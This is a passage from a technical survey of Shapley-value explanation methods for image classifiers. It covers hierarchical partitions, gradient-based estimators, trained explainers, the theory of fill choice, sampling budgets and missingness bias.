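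where all three quantities describe the merged region, until only the complete image is left. Similar colours merge early, and the area term keeps the tree from becoming too lopsided. Building the tree requires no runs of the classifier. The method then divides the image from the top of the tree downwards, with the same Owen formula and the same rule for choosing the next cut as the partition explainer.

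The experiments gave both methods budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations on seven tasks:

| Task | Model | Images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet50 | 574 |
| ImageNet photographs | Artificial linear model | 574 |
| ImageNet photographs | Swin transformer | 621 |
| ImageNet photographs | Vision transformer | 593 |
| Object detection, MS-COCO | YOLO11s | 274 |
| Facial attributes, CelebA | Convolutional network | 400 |
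| Defects in hazelnuts, MVTec | Reconstruction model | 280 |

Two of the four scores tracked the model's output as pixels appeared or disappeared in order of importance. The other two measured how well the highest-scoring pixels overlapped with a human outline of the object. Averaged over the tasks, ShapBPT did better than the partition explainer on all four scores, and with 100 evaluations it already beat most of the other methods. On ResNet50, however, rectangular cuts did slightly better when the highest-scoring pixels appeared first, and Grad-CAM matched ShapBPT's overlap with the outlines.

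The overlap scores favour ShapBPT somewhat, because its regions are built to follow visible edges. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate explanation would overlap poorly with the boat's outline.

The artificial linear model is a cleaner test. Its output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible, so every pixel of the object has the same exact Shapley value and every other pixel has zero. Owen values equal Shapley values here, whichever tree the method uses. ShapBPT was more accurate than the partition explainer at each of the three budgets, and in further runs with 100 to 2,000 evaluations, rectangular cuts needed many more evaluations for similar results. But this model has no joint effects, and the only difficulty is finding the object's outline, which is what ShapBPT does best. For the real classifiers, the two trees can give different Owen values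 even with unlimited evaluations, and the experiments did not measure which were closer to the Shapley values.

The quality of the tree depends mostly on colour. In a test on 100 images with 100 evaluations each, leaving colour out of the distance reduced the best overlap with the object by 24%, while leaving out the perimeter reduced it by about 4%. The method could therefore have difficulty with an object whose colours match its background, although the experiments did not test this case separately.

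*ShapBPT* also includes a small user study in which twenty graduate students ranked explanations of four images by how much each one helped them understand the prediction. They put ShapBPT first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the partition explainer in 6%. In pairwise tests, only ShapBPT's lead over the partition explainer was statistically significant. Participants said they liked the crisp, clean appearance of ShapBPT's explanations, which is a reason to prefer them for presentation but not evidence that the scores are correct.

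### Restoring thousands of pixels in one step

Dividing an image into parts still assumes that neighbouring pixels can share a score. In *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) score every colour value of every pixel separately. Their method restores many of these values in each step of a removal cycle and uses gradients to divide the change in output among them. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input value changes slightly, and a neural network can compute the gradients for all its inputs in one pass.

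The method builds on integrated gradients, an older technique that gradually fades the image in from the fill. At each stage of the fade, it records the gradient for every input, then averages these over the whole fade and multiplies by the total change in that input:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt$$

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), where F is the model's output, x is the image and x′ is the fill.

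Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley puts the inputs in a random order, divides the order into a chosen number of steps and applies integrated gradients to each step in turn. All the inputs in a step fade in together, while those from earlier steps stay visible and those from later steps stay hidden. Averaging over all orders gives the final scores. The method is the same as integrated gradients when there is only one step, and it gives the Shapley values when each step contains one input.

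A small example shows why a moderate number of steps can be enough. Suppose two inputs, x and y, each rise from 0 to 1, and the output is $x^2y$. The output stays at 0 until both inputs are restored, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 to x and 1/3 to y because it fades both in together, and at partial values the output depends more strongly on x. If the method divides a large set of inputs into eight steps, x and y land in the same step about one time in eight. Otherwise they appear one after the other, as in an ordinary removal cycle. Averaged over both cases, the score for x is 0.52, close to the exact 0.50.

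To save further computation, the Monte Carlo version samples random orders and computes the gradient at one random point of each fade. Its estimates are unbiased for the chosen number of steps, but the scores from a single cycle may not add up to the correct total. For example, suppose the output equals the input when the input is positive and is zero otherwise. If the input rises from −2 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient halfway is zero. A sample taken there gives the input a score of zero, an error that only averaging over many samples corrects.

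Schut and colleagues measured the time for one cycle on a single graphics processor:

| Classifier | Separate inputs | Ordinary removal cycle | 8 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.33 s | 0.014 s | 0.40 s |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 150,528 | 696 s | 0.23 s | 3.7 s |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 442,368 | 6,064 s | 0.28 s | 4.5 s |

For the vision transformer, an eight-step cycle was over 20,000 times faster than an ordinary one. But on the small network, 128 steps took longer than restoring all 784 pixels individually, because a gradient takes more computation than an evaluation.

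These savings are relative to a procedure that requires a great deal of computation. The main experiments used 1,024 cycles of eight steps, or 8,192 gradient computations, which took about four minutes per image on ResNet50. Ordinary removal cycles would take eight days. An analyst limited to 2,000 model runs could complete at most 250 of the eight-step cycles. The method also requires access to the network's gradients, so it cannot be used on models that only return predictions.

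Its accuracy is well established only for small images. Schut and colleagues compared it with 10,000 ordinary removal cycles on 40 Fashion-MNIST images, using the normalised squared error from the benchmarks above. With eight or more steps, the error after 10,000 cycles was close to zero. With one step, which is integrated gradients, the error stayed above 1.1, worse than the score of 1 for an explanation of all zeros.

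For ImageNet, ordinary cycles are too slow to produce a reliable reference, so Schut and colleagues used 10,000 cycles of their own method with 128 steps. The results changed little beyond 16 steps on the vision transformer and 64 on ResNet50. This suggests that they had converged, but also that the eight steps in the main experiments leave some error, particularly on ResNet50. A comparison with 100 ordinary cycles for ResNet50 and 30 for the vision transformer was inconclusive because the ordinary-cycle estimates were still noisy.

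### Training a network to predict the scores

All the methods so far start again with every new image. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a second network, the explainer, to predict the scores of any image in one pass. Training does not require exact Shapley values. It uses the same squared error as KernelSHAP, averaged over many images:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S)-v_x(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

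Here $v_x$ is the value function for image x, $\phi_i(x;\theta)$ is the explainer's score for region i, and θ stands for the explainer's adjustable settings. The coalitions S come from KernelSHAP's sampling distribution. Each training step draws some images and coalitions, runs the classifier on the partly hidden images and adjusts θ to reduce the error. FastSHAP divides any shortfall equally among the regions so that the scores add up to the correct total.

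The Shapley values are the scores that minimise this error over all coalitions, so an explainer that reached the minimum on every image would be exact. A real explainer is limited by its size and training data, and running it again does not reduce the error because it returns the same scores every time.

ViT Shapley, from Covert, Kim and Lee, uses this objective with a vision transformer as the explainer and scores image patches. Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025), in *SALVAGE*, adopt its experimental set-up but change the objective. Their explainer predicts two numbers for each patch and class, $\phi_i^+$ for when the patch is visible and $\phi_i^-$ for when it is hidden. It adds up the numbers that apply to a coalition and converts the totals into class probabilities:

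$$u(S)=\text{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i^+ +\sum_{i\notin S}\phi_i^-\Bigr)$$

Training brings u(S) close to the classifier's own probabilities, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. A patch's final score is $\phi_i^+-\phi_i^-$.

SALVAGE also changes how it samples coalitions during training. When a photograph contains a large object, most random coalitions show enough of it for a confident prediction, so the explainer trains on few examples where the prediction fails. SALVAGE therefore uses the explainer's current scores to choose patches. Half of the coalitions favour high-scoring patches and half favour low-scoring ones.

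Both changes weaken the link to Shapley values. SALVAGE drops KernelSHAP's squared error, weights and constraint on the total, so the proof that the minimum gives exact Shapley values does not apply to its scores, and Naouar and colleagues did not compare them with exact Shapley values. They tested the rankings by removing patches. Their main measure takes the average output when the lowest-scoring patches disappear first and subtracts the average when the highest-scoring ones do:

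| Dataset | ViT Shapley | SALVAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 61.1 | 68.5 |
| ImageNette, ten ImageNet classes | 40.3 | 51.3 |
| Bone X-rays | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| White blood cells | 57.4 | 69.7 |

SALVAGE came first on all four datasets, ahead of ten other methods. Almost all of its advantage over ViT Shapley came from tests that remove the highest-scoring patches, which suggests it finds more of the patches that can support a prediction. When the two changes were tested separately, the new objective helped on three datasets but did slightly worse than squared error on the X-rays. Guided sampling clearly helped on ImageNette and the X-rays and made little difference on the other two.

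Naouar and colleagues trained the classifier behind these scores for 25 passes through the data and then for another 50 on partly masked images, so that its outputs on such images would be more meaningful. This extra training can reduce missingness bias, but it also changes the network. To explain a classifier already in use, an analyst would need to train a copy on masked images and check that the copy makes its predictions for the same reasons as the original. Matching predictions on complete images would not be enough to show this.

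### When training an explainer pays off

The explainers for SALVAGE trained for about 18,000 steps, with 64 images per batch and 32 coalitions per image. If every step uses a full batch, this is about 37 million evaluations, not counting the computation for training the explainer. After training, explaining an image takes one run of the explainer.

How many images justify this cost depends on the alternative:

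| Evaluations per image without an explainer | Images needed to recover 37 million evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | About 18,400 |
| 10,000 | About 3,700 |
| 100,000 | About 370 |

The last row corresponds to the number of samples that KernelSHAP needs to converge on vision transformers, according to Covert, Kim and Lee. The comparison assumes equal accuracy, which none of these experiments establish. An explainer makes sense for a hospital that runs the same classifier on thousands of scans, or an application that must respond immediately. It makes little sense for a few dozen images, or for a classifier that is often retrained, since each new version may need a new explainer.

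Naouar and colleagues also warn that an explainer is not guaranteed to agree with its classifier, especially on images that differ from the training data. They propose using the explainer as the classifier, by adding up its scores for visible patches. This reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 98.9% on ImageNette and from 95.9% to 93.6% on the pets. A simpler precaution is to run removal cycles on a sample of new images and check whether the explainer's scores lie within a few standard errors of the results.

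### Vision-language models

Vision-language models generate text answers to questions about images. They often have billions of parameters, so a single evaluation can take far longer than it does for an ordinary classifier.

*Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small surrogate network for each image to reduce the number of evaluations of the full model. The image is divided into a 12 by 12 grid, and the value of a set of patches is the probability that the model gives its original answer when only those patches are visible. The surrogate has two layers and learns to predict this probability from 144 zeros and ones that mark which patches are hidden or visible. Shapley values are then estimated by sampling with the surrogate, which takes almost no time.

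The large model only has to run on the coalitions used to train the surrogate. But as with the uncorrected boosted trees described earlier, sampling more coalitions from the surrogate brings the scores closer to the surrogate's Shapley values, which may differ from the large model's. Regression MSR's correction could in principle work here too, though it would require some further runs of the large model.

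Zhu and colleagues also built a dataset for comparing explanations with human judgement. Sixty participants answered questions such as whether an image contains a snowboard, and marked the three patches that most influenced their answers. The final dataset has 891 images, and an explanation scores well if its most important patches are close to the marked ones. This tests whether an explanation looks reasonable to people, but a model may rely on patches that people ignore, so the test cannot show whether the surrogate's scores match the large model's Shapley values.

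*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* trains an explainer instead. Its value function measures how far a coalition moves the model's answer towards the answer the model would give from the text alone. The players are the words or word pieces of the question and groups of image patches. The method hides a player by blocking the model's attention to it, so it needs no fill colour.

FastSHAP runs the model on new coalitions throughout training, which would take too much computation here. The study's explainer, Seq2SHAP, therefore uses a fixed set of coalitions for each training example. It runs the vision-language model on them once, stores the outputs and uses them to compute a KernelSHAP estimate, which serves as the training target. These estimates are noisy, but much of the noise can average out over many examples because the estimates have little bias.

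After training, explaining a new example takes two runs of the vision-language model and one of the explainer. This made Seq2SHAP 187 times faster than KernelSHAP, and its scores closely matched KernelSHAP's. The match is evidence that the explainer learned its targets, but it does not measure the error against exact values, because KernelSHAP's scores are also estimates. The training objective also emphasises the relative sizes of the scores within the text and within the image, and one summary score for the whole example, so the absolute score of a single image region may be less reliable.

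Computing each training target for Seq2SHAP takes as many runs of the large model as explaining that example directly with KernelSHAP. Seq2SHAP therefore saves computation overall once it has explained more new examples than it was trained on, or somewhat later if the explainer's own training is included.

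## What the fill does to the values in theory

The fill is part of the value function, so no estimator can remove its effect on the scores. A region's exact Shapley value can differ between a black fill and a grey fill, because each value measures how much the region raises the output compared with that fill.

In the three-region example, black fill gave A a score of 0.50, B 0.30 and C 0. Suppose that C is a black object that the classifier does use, and that the analyst switches to grey:

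| Visible regions | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Grey fill | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The Shapley formula now gives

$$\phi_A=\tfrac{0.30}{3}+\tfrac{0.50}{6}+\tfrac{0.40}{6}+\tfrac{0.60}{3}=0.45$$

$$\phi_B=\tfrac{0.10}{3}+\tfrac{0.30}{6}+\tfrac{0.10}{6}+\tfrac{0.30}{3}=0.20$$

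$$\phi_C=\tfrac{0.10}{3}+\tfrac{0.20}{6}+\tfrac{0.10}{6}+\tfrac{0.20}{3}=0.15$$

Both sets of scores add up to 0.80, because the all-black and all-grey images happen to give the same output. Neither game has a joint effect of more than two regions, so averaging over one order and its reverse gives the exact scores under each fill. The 0.15 difference in C's score between the fills is therefore not due to sampling.

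The fill also affects how much sampling the scores need. Across orders, A's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.10 under black and about 0.13 under grey, so grey needs about 1.6 times as many independent cycles for the same standard error. The difference between fills can be larger. In *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which explains predictions about small molecules, the outputs for different coalitions had a standard deviation of about 0.2 when removed atoms took average values and about 6.5 when they took the value one.

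### Why a region that matches the fill scores zero

Write x for the image, x′ for the fill and f for the model's output for the chosen class. With a fixed fill, the value function is

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{N\setminus S})$$

where the visible regions come from the image and the rest from the fill. Now suppose that region i already looks exactly like the fill, so that $x_i=x'_i$. Restoring i to any coalition S replaces its pixels with identical pixels. The model receives the same image before and after, so

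$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=0\quad\text{for every }S$$

The Shapley value is a weighted sum of these differences, so it is zero. The proof uses no property of f, so it holds for every classifier, including one that depends heavily on region i. This is why C scores 0 under black fill. Its contribution is zero in every removal cycle, which makes its estimated standard error zero too, so the usual check on sampling noise does not reveal the problem.

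A region that nearly matches the fill can have the same problem to a lesser degree. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, assume that a model's output changes by at most L times the change in its input, which holds for most deep networks for some L. A region's score then cannot exceed L times the distance between the region and the fill. L can be very large, so a dark grey object may still score highly against a black fill, but the limit falls to zero as the object darkens to black.

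Sometimes the user wants a feature to score zero. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of a rejected loan applicant, who can finish school but can't become younger. If the fill has the applicant's own age, age scores zero and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. For a medical image, the fill could be an earlier scan of the same patient. If the two scans line up, only the parts that have changed could receive credit.

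### Three ways to define absence

Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish three kinds of Shapley value by what happens to the hidden features. Baseline Shapley uses one fixed fill, as above. Random-baseline Shapley draws the fill from a distribution D, such as the training images, and averages the outputs:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\bigl[f(x_S,\,x'_{N\setminus S})\bigr]$$

If the model's output is averaged over randomly drawn fills, then by linearity the resulting scores are the average of the baseline Shapley values for the individual fills. If black and grey are equally likely, A, B and C score 0.475, 0.25 and 0.075.

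Conditional Shapley also averages over images, but only those that agree with the visible regions:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim D}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The hidden regions now have to fit the visible ones. Suppose that half of all images show a boat on water and the other half a car on a road. A classifier gives "boat" an output of 1 if the vehicle is a boat and 0 otherwise, and never uses the background. For an image of a boat, the two definitions give:

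| Visible regions | none | Vehicle | Background | Both | Vehicle's score | Background's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-baseline | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Once the water is visible, only boats are consistent with it, so the conditional average rises to 1 and the water gets half the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a serious fault. In a fairness audit, a model could appear to use a characteristic it ignores. Chen and colleagues describe a real mortality model that did not include body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. But they also point out that spreading credit this way can help reveal a model that relies on a protected characteristic through related features. Conditional values therefore show which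 regions carry information about the model's output, rather than what the model computes, which is what random-baseline values show.

The two definitions agree if the features are independent and, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, only then. The regions of a photograph are far from independent, so the choice matters for images.

Each definition satisfies the four Shapley properties for its own value function, so the properties cannot be used to choose between them. Sundararajan and Najmi proved a stronger result for baseline Shapley, stated in terms of the model instead of the value function. For a given fill, baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies a list of conditions including linearity, symmetry and a zero score for any feature the model ignores. The theorem assumes the fill has already been chosen, so it does not help in choosing between black and grey.

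### What each common fill assumes

A black fill needs no data or extra model, and on white digits against a black background it naturally means the absence of ink. In photographs, black doesn't mean absence, because it can be the color of a cat's fur or a night sky. Black squares also have sharp edges that may affect the prediction. The meaning of zero also depends on how the data are encoded. Chen and colleagues show a linear model in which being male scores 0 or −10 depending on whether the data encode men as 0 or 1, although the model and the person are the same. Captum's default fill of zeros has the same ambiguity.

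The dataset mean has a better theoretical justification. Covert and colleagues derive it from the conditional average in two steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]\approx\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{N\setminus S})\bigr]\approx f\bigl(x_S,\mathbb{E}[X_{N\setminus S}]\bigr)$$

The first step assumes that hidden and visible regions are independent, and the second assumes that the model is linear. Neither assumption holds for photographs and neural networks, so the mean is a rough approximation at best. Filling with the mean also cannot give credit to regions that already have the average colour.

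Blur avoids hard edges and keeps the colours of the scene, but it leaves some of the region's information in place. Covert and colleagues give the example of a mountain, which is still recognisable after blurring removes its details. By their definition, blur does not fully remove a region, because the model's output still depends on what was there. The zero-score proof also applies to blur. A patch of even blue sky is identical to its blurred version, so it scores zero however strongly the sky affects the prediction.

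Filling removed regions with parts of random training images largely solves the matching problem, since a region is guaranteed a score of zero only if it matches every possible fill. These fills also have natural colours and textures. But the resulting inputs are collages, such as a dog's head above part of a kitchen, and a random fill may contain another dog. The choice of images also affects what the scores explain. They explain why the output for "terrier" is higher than for a typical image if the fills come from all training images, or higher than for a typical dog if the fills come only from photographs of dogs.

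Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the hidden regions so that they fit the visible ones. A perfect generator would draw from the true conditional distribution, so each filled image would give one sample for estimating the conditional average. Real generators do worse as more of the image is hidden. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint important patches as the classifier's second-choice class. It repaints at most half of the image, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object, and it repaints patches because the generator does poorly on scattered pixels. An inpainter without a target class may behave differently, but about half of the Shapley formula's weight falls on images with more than half of their regions hidden.

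### A clear contrast or a realistic image

The best argument for a fixed fill is that the scores have a clear meaning. They divide up the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the fill, and anyone with the model and the fill can reproduce them. One evaluation gives a coalition's exact value, so the only error comes from sampling coalitions. The main objection is that this comparison may be irrelevant, since few people want to know why the model's output differs between a photograph of a cat and a black rectangle. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which studies tabular data, reports that a neutral reference rarely exists and that the scores are highly sensitive to the choice of reference. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that model physical systems, recommends reporting the fill with the scores, because maps for different fills need not be correlated.

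Supporters of conditional fills argue that if f(x) is the probability of a class given the whole image, then v(S) should be the probability of that class given only the visible regions. Covert and colleagues proved that, for a given distribution of images, the conditional average is the only way to define v that obeys the laws of probability. A black fill also obeys them, but only for a distribution in which the hidden regions are always black.

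Realistic images also make explanations harder to manipulate. Lin and colleagues compare two models, f and g, whose outputs differ by at most ε on realistic images and never exceed B in size. If Q is the probability that a filled image is realistic, then

$$|v_f(S)-v_g(S)|\le \varepsilon\,Q+2B\,(1-Q)$$

Q is 1 with conditional fills, so models that behave alike on real images receive similar scores. But Q may be close to 0 with a black fill, and the bound then becomes 2B, which is no restriction. Earlier researchers had exploited this lack of restriction by altering models to hide their use of sensitive features from LIME and SHAP, and others found that conditional fills could reveal that use.

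Nobody knows the true conditional distribution of photographs. Averaging over training images that match the visible regions does not work, because usually only the image itself matches. Every non-empty coalition then has the value f(x), and the region that appears first in an order gets all the credit. As Sundararajan and Najmi point out, every region then gets the same score. If the output rises from 0.10 to 0.90 in an image of 196 patches, each patch scores about 0.004, regardless of which patches the classifier relies on.

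Analysts therefore have to train a second model, which can be an inpainter or a surrogate that learns to predict f(x) from the visible regions alone. Training with squared error leads the surrogate towards the conditional average, which is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error. Chen and colleagues consider the surrogate simpler to train and often more accurate, and it needs only one run per coalition, but a good inpainter can be reused for any classifier. Errors in either model become errors in the scores and are hard to measure without the true distribution. Conditional scores can also be less stable, since a small change in the visible regions can make quite different completions likely. Some recent methods, including *InstaSHAP* (2025), still use conditional values throughout to avoid unrealistic inputs.

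Realism matters less for debugging a classifier, where the goal is to find which pixels the computation uses. Fixed and random fills show this more directly, even when the filled images look strange.

### Fills designed to be neutral

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, tried to derive the fill from the classifier, choosing one for which the output equals the decision threshold, such as a probability of 0.5. The Shapley values then add up to the image's output minus the threshold, so a positive total means a "yes" and a negative total means a "no".

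Many inputs can produce an output of 0.5, so Izzo and colleagues add a rule that treats features alike. In a single-layer network, they set each feature with a positive weight to the same percentile p of its distribution, and those with a negative weight to percentile 1 − p. As p goes from 0 to 1, the output rises continuously from its lowest value to its highest, so it must cross the 0.5 threshold. For deeper networks they work backwards one layer at a time, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

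The neutral fill was tested on synthetic data with five features and on credit-card data with 23. It was the only fill for which the model's confidence fell steadily to zero as features were removed. Applying it to photographs would be difficult even without the computational problem, because a classifier with a thousand classes has no single threshold, and a fill that is neutral when it covers the whole image may not be neutral when it covers only part of it.

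In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) instead look for the fill that makes the game simplest. They argue that a poor fill leaves part of a joint effect in place, and that this part appears as extra effects of smaller groups. Take the function $(x_1-2)(x_2-3)$ at the input (3, 4), where its value is 1. With a fill of (2, 3), the output is 0 unless both inputs are visible, so the only effect is joint and each input scores 0.5. With a fill of (1, 1), the output is 2 with neither visible, −2 with only the first, −1 with only the second and 1 with both. The function now appears to have individual effects of −4 for the first input and −3 for the second, plus a joint effect of 6, so the scores are −1 and 0.

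Their method adjusts the fill by gradient descent to reduce the effects that appear when few regions are visible. To compare fills, they hid random parts of 20 images each from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They then added up the strengths of all the effects in the partly hidden images, subtracted the amount found in white noise, and divided by the total for the original images. Lower is better:

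| Fill | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Black was the worst fill on MNIST but better than the mean and blur on CIFAR-10, so even the order of the simple fills depends on the data and the network. The learned fill's lead is less informative because its training reduces much the same effects that are being measured. A second test used a decision tree built for MNIST, with reference Shapley values derived from the tree's structure. The learned fill got 96.8% of the scores right, compared with about 93% for black, the mean and SHAP's default. The improvement is modest, and the reference values depend on the assumption that the simplest account of a model is the correct one.

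Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, criticises random and conditional fills for introducing evidence of their own. In one example, a classifier labels the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Replacing "confusing" with "brief" gives an output of 0.03 for "negative". Also replacing "plot" with "practice" raises it to 0.51, so "plot" appears to count strongly against the negative label. An image fill that contains part of another animal could have the same effect. Lu acknowledges that some of this effect is sampling noise, which more fills would average out. But some of it comes from the comparison between words, since "plot" may really be less negative than its usual replacements.

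Lu's remedy multiplies the output without the word by a weight between 0 and 1, which is highest when the classifier is most uncertain about the label given only the replacement. The output with the word is unchanged. On five text datasets, this improved the rankings from both kinds of fill, but the results are no longer Shapley values. If a word has no effect, and the output is 0.90 with or without it, a weight of 0.5 gives it a score of 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 instead of zero. Images pose a further problem, because measuring the classifier's uncertainty about a replacement patch by itself requires a fill for the rest of the picture.

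### Splitting a budget between fills and coalitions

Random fills add a second source of noise, and the analyst must decide how many to try for each coalition. Izzo and colleagues object that the computation grows in proportion to the number of fills. This is true if the analyst evaluates every coalition with every fill, but sampling makes that unnecessary.

Suppose the analyst measures region i's contribution to a random coalition with K random fills, averages the K results, and repeats this with new coalitions until the total number of measurements is T. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between coalitions, after averaging over all fills, and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance between fills within a coalition. There are T/K coalitions, so the variance of the estimated score is

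$$\frac{K}{T}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right)=\frac{K\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}{T}$$

For a fixed number of measurements, only the between-coalition part of the variance grows with K, so K = 1 is best. A second fill for the same coalition reduces only the noise from the fill, while a new coalition with a new fill also reduces the noise from sampling coalitions. If black and grey fills are equally likely in the three-region example, region A has $\sigma_b^2=0.0123$ and $\sigma_w^2=0.00125$. With 50 measurements, the standard error is 0.016 with one fill per coalition and 0.050 with ten fills for each of five coalitions.

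The simplest approach in a removal cycle is to draw one training image as the fill for the whole cycle and a new one for the next. The changes within each cycle still add up to the difference between the complete image and that fill. Each cycle needs its own all-fill image, so m cycles over n regions take mn + 1 evaluations. Ten cycles over 196 patches take 1,961, which is within a budget of 2,000. Using one fill for several orders would be wasteful for the same reason as using several fills for one coalition. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) found a similar pattern in games with random values, where sampling more games reduced the dominant source of noise.

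The same reasoning applies to KernelSHAP, because its scores are weighted sums of the outputs once the coalitions are fixed. It does not apply to an estimator such as ShaplEIG, whose Gaussian process fits every output exactly and would attribute differences between fills to joint effects.

One fill per coalition also fails if the value function takes a logarithm after averaging. Covert and colleagues list explanations of a model's loss among the common choices, and for the usual classification loss, v(S) is the logarithm of the averaged probability of the correct class. The logarithm of an average is higher than the average of the logarithms, so estimates from a few fills are too low. Suppose that a partly hidden image gives a probability of 0.9 with half of the fills and 0.1 with the other half. The average is 0.5, and its natural logarithm is −0.693. The expected estimates are:

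| Fills per coalition | Expected estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.204 | −0.511 |
| 2 | −0.949 | −0.255 |
| 10 | −0.729 | −0.036 |

Sampling more coalitions does not reduce this bias. It also does not cancel when the analyst subtracts one output from another, because its size depends on how much the fill affects the output, and it is zero when the whole image is visible. If the all-fill image behaves as in the table, using one fill per coalition makes the sum of the scores 0.511 too high.

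The analyst can avoid the problem by averaging the logarithms themselves, for which K = 1 is again unbiased, but this is a different value function with different Shapley values. To keep the original one, K has to grow with the budget. For larger K, the bias in a region's score is roughly b/K for some constant b, so the expected squared error is about

$$\frac{b^2}{K^2}+\frac{K\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}{T}$$

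where the variances now refer to contributions on the logarithmic scale. This is smallest when K is about $(2b^2T/\sigma_b^2)^{1/3}$, so a budget eight times as large calls for twice as many fills per coalition and four times as many coalitions.

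## How classifiers respond to blacked-out regions

When half of a cat photograph is blacked out, a standard convolutional network may predict "crossword puzzle", whereas a classifier that ignored the black half would still predict "cat", or at least another animal. Such a systematic shift, caused by the fill itself and not by the loss of information, is called missingness bias. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term and measured the bias on 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

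### Black patches in ImageNet photographs

Jain and colleagues divided each photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them, either in random order, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient. They based salience, a rough measure of relevance, on the saliency map of a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. For the ResNet-50 itself, they turned removed patches black.

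The network predicted the thousand classes about equally often on complete photographs. When a random half of each photograph was blacked out, it predicted a few unrelated classes far too often, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A grid of black squares looks something like a crossword, so the network seems to be classifying the pattern made by the fill.

Individual predictions also changed quickly, even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. Losing some background should not change a prediction from flatworm to jigsaw puzzle, so the fill is a more likely cause than the missing information. To see whether the new predictions were reasonable, Jain and colleagues compared them with the old ones using WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. A change from one breed of terrier to another counts as a small error, and a change from terrier to maze as a large one.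 Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet-50's predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture.

Filling regions with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results similar to black. Blur caused less bias, but it also hides less. The bias also appeared with superpixels and in several other convolutional networks, and it was weaker with very large patches.

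### Dropping tokens instead of covering pixels

With a vision transformer, an analyst can leave a patch out instead of filling it. The network first turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers exchange information between tokens and accept any number of them, so the analyst can delete the tokens of the hidden patches and run the rest of the network on the remaining tokens.

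Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S, a transformer about the same size as the ResNet-50, on images with blacked-out patches. With half of the patches gone, its predictions were still spread about evenly across the classes. It kept its original prediction through the loss of many more patches than the ResNet-50 did, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

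Some of this advantage comes from the network itself. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the same transformer instead of dropping their tokens, it still showed much less bias than the ResNet-50. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further.

Retraining also helped the ResNet-50. Jain and colleagues trained a new copy with half of the patches blacked out at random, and this copy could lose far more patches before its predictions changed. Retraining the transformer in the same way, but with tokens dropped instead of blacked out, made little difference. They concluded that convolutional networks, unlike transformers, need retraining before this kind of analysis.

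### Explanations that depend on the fill colour

Jain and colleagues used LIME to test whether the bias affects the explanations. LIME hides random sets of regions and fits a linear function to the model's outputs. These tests did not use Shapley values, so they are only indirect evidence about Shapley attributions.

They explained each photograph once with each of eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full brightness. For every pair of colours, they compared the k highest-scoring patches using Jaccard similarity, the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random sets of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, which gives a similarity of about 0.05. Across the 28 pairs of colours, the ResNet-50's explanations agreed little more than random ones did.

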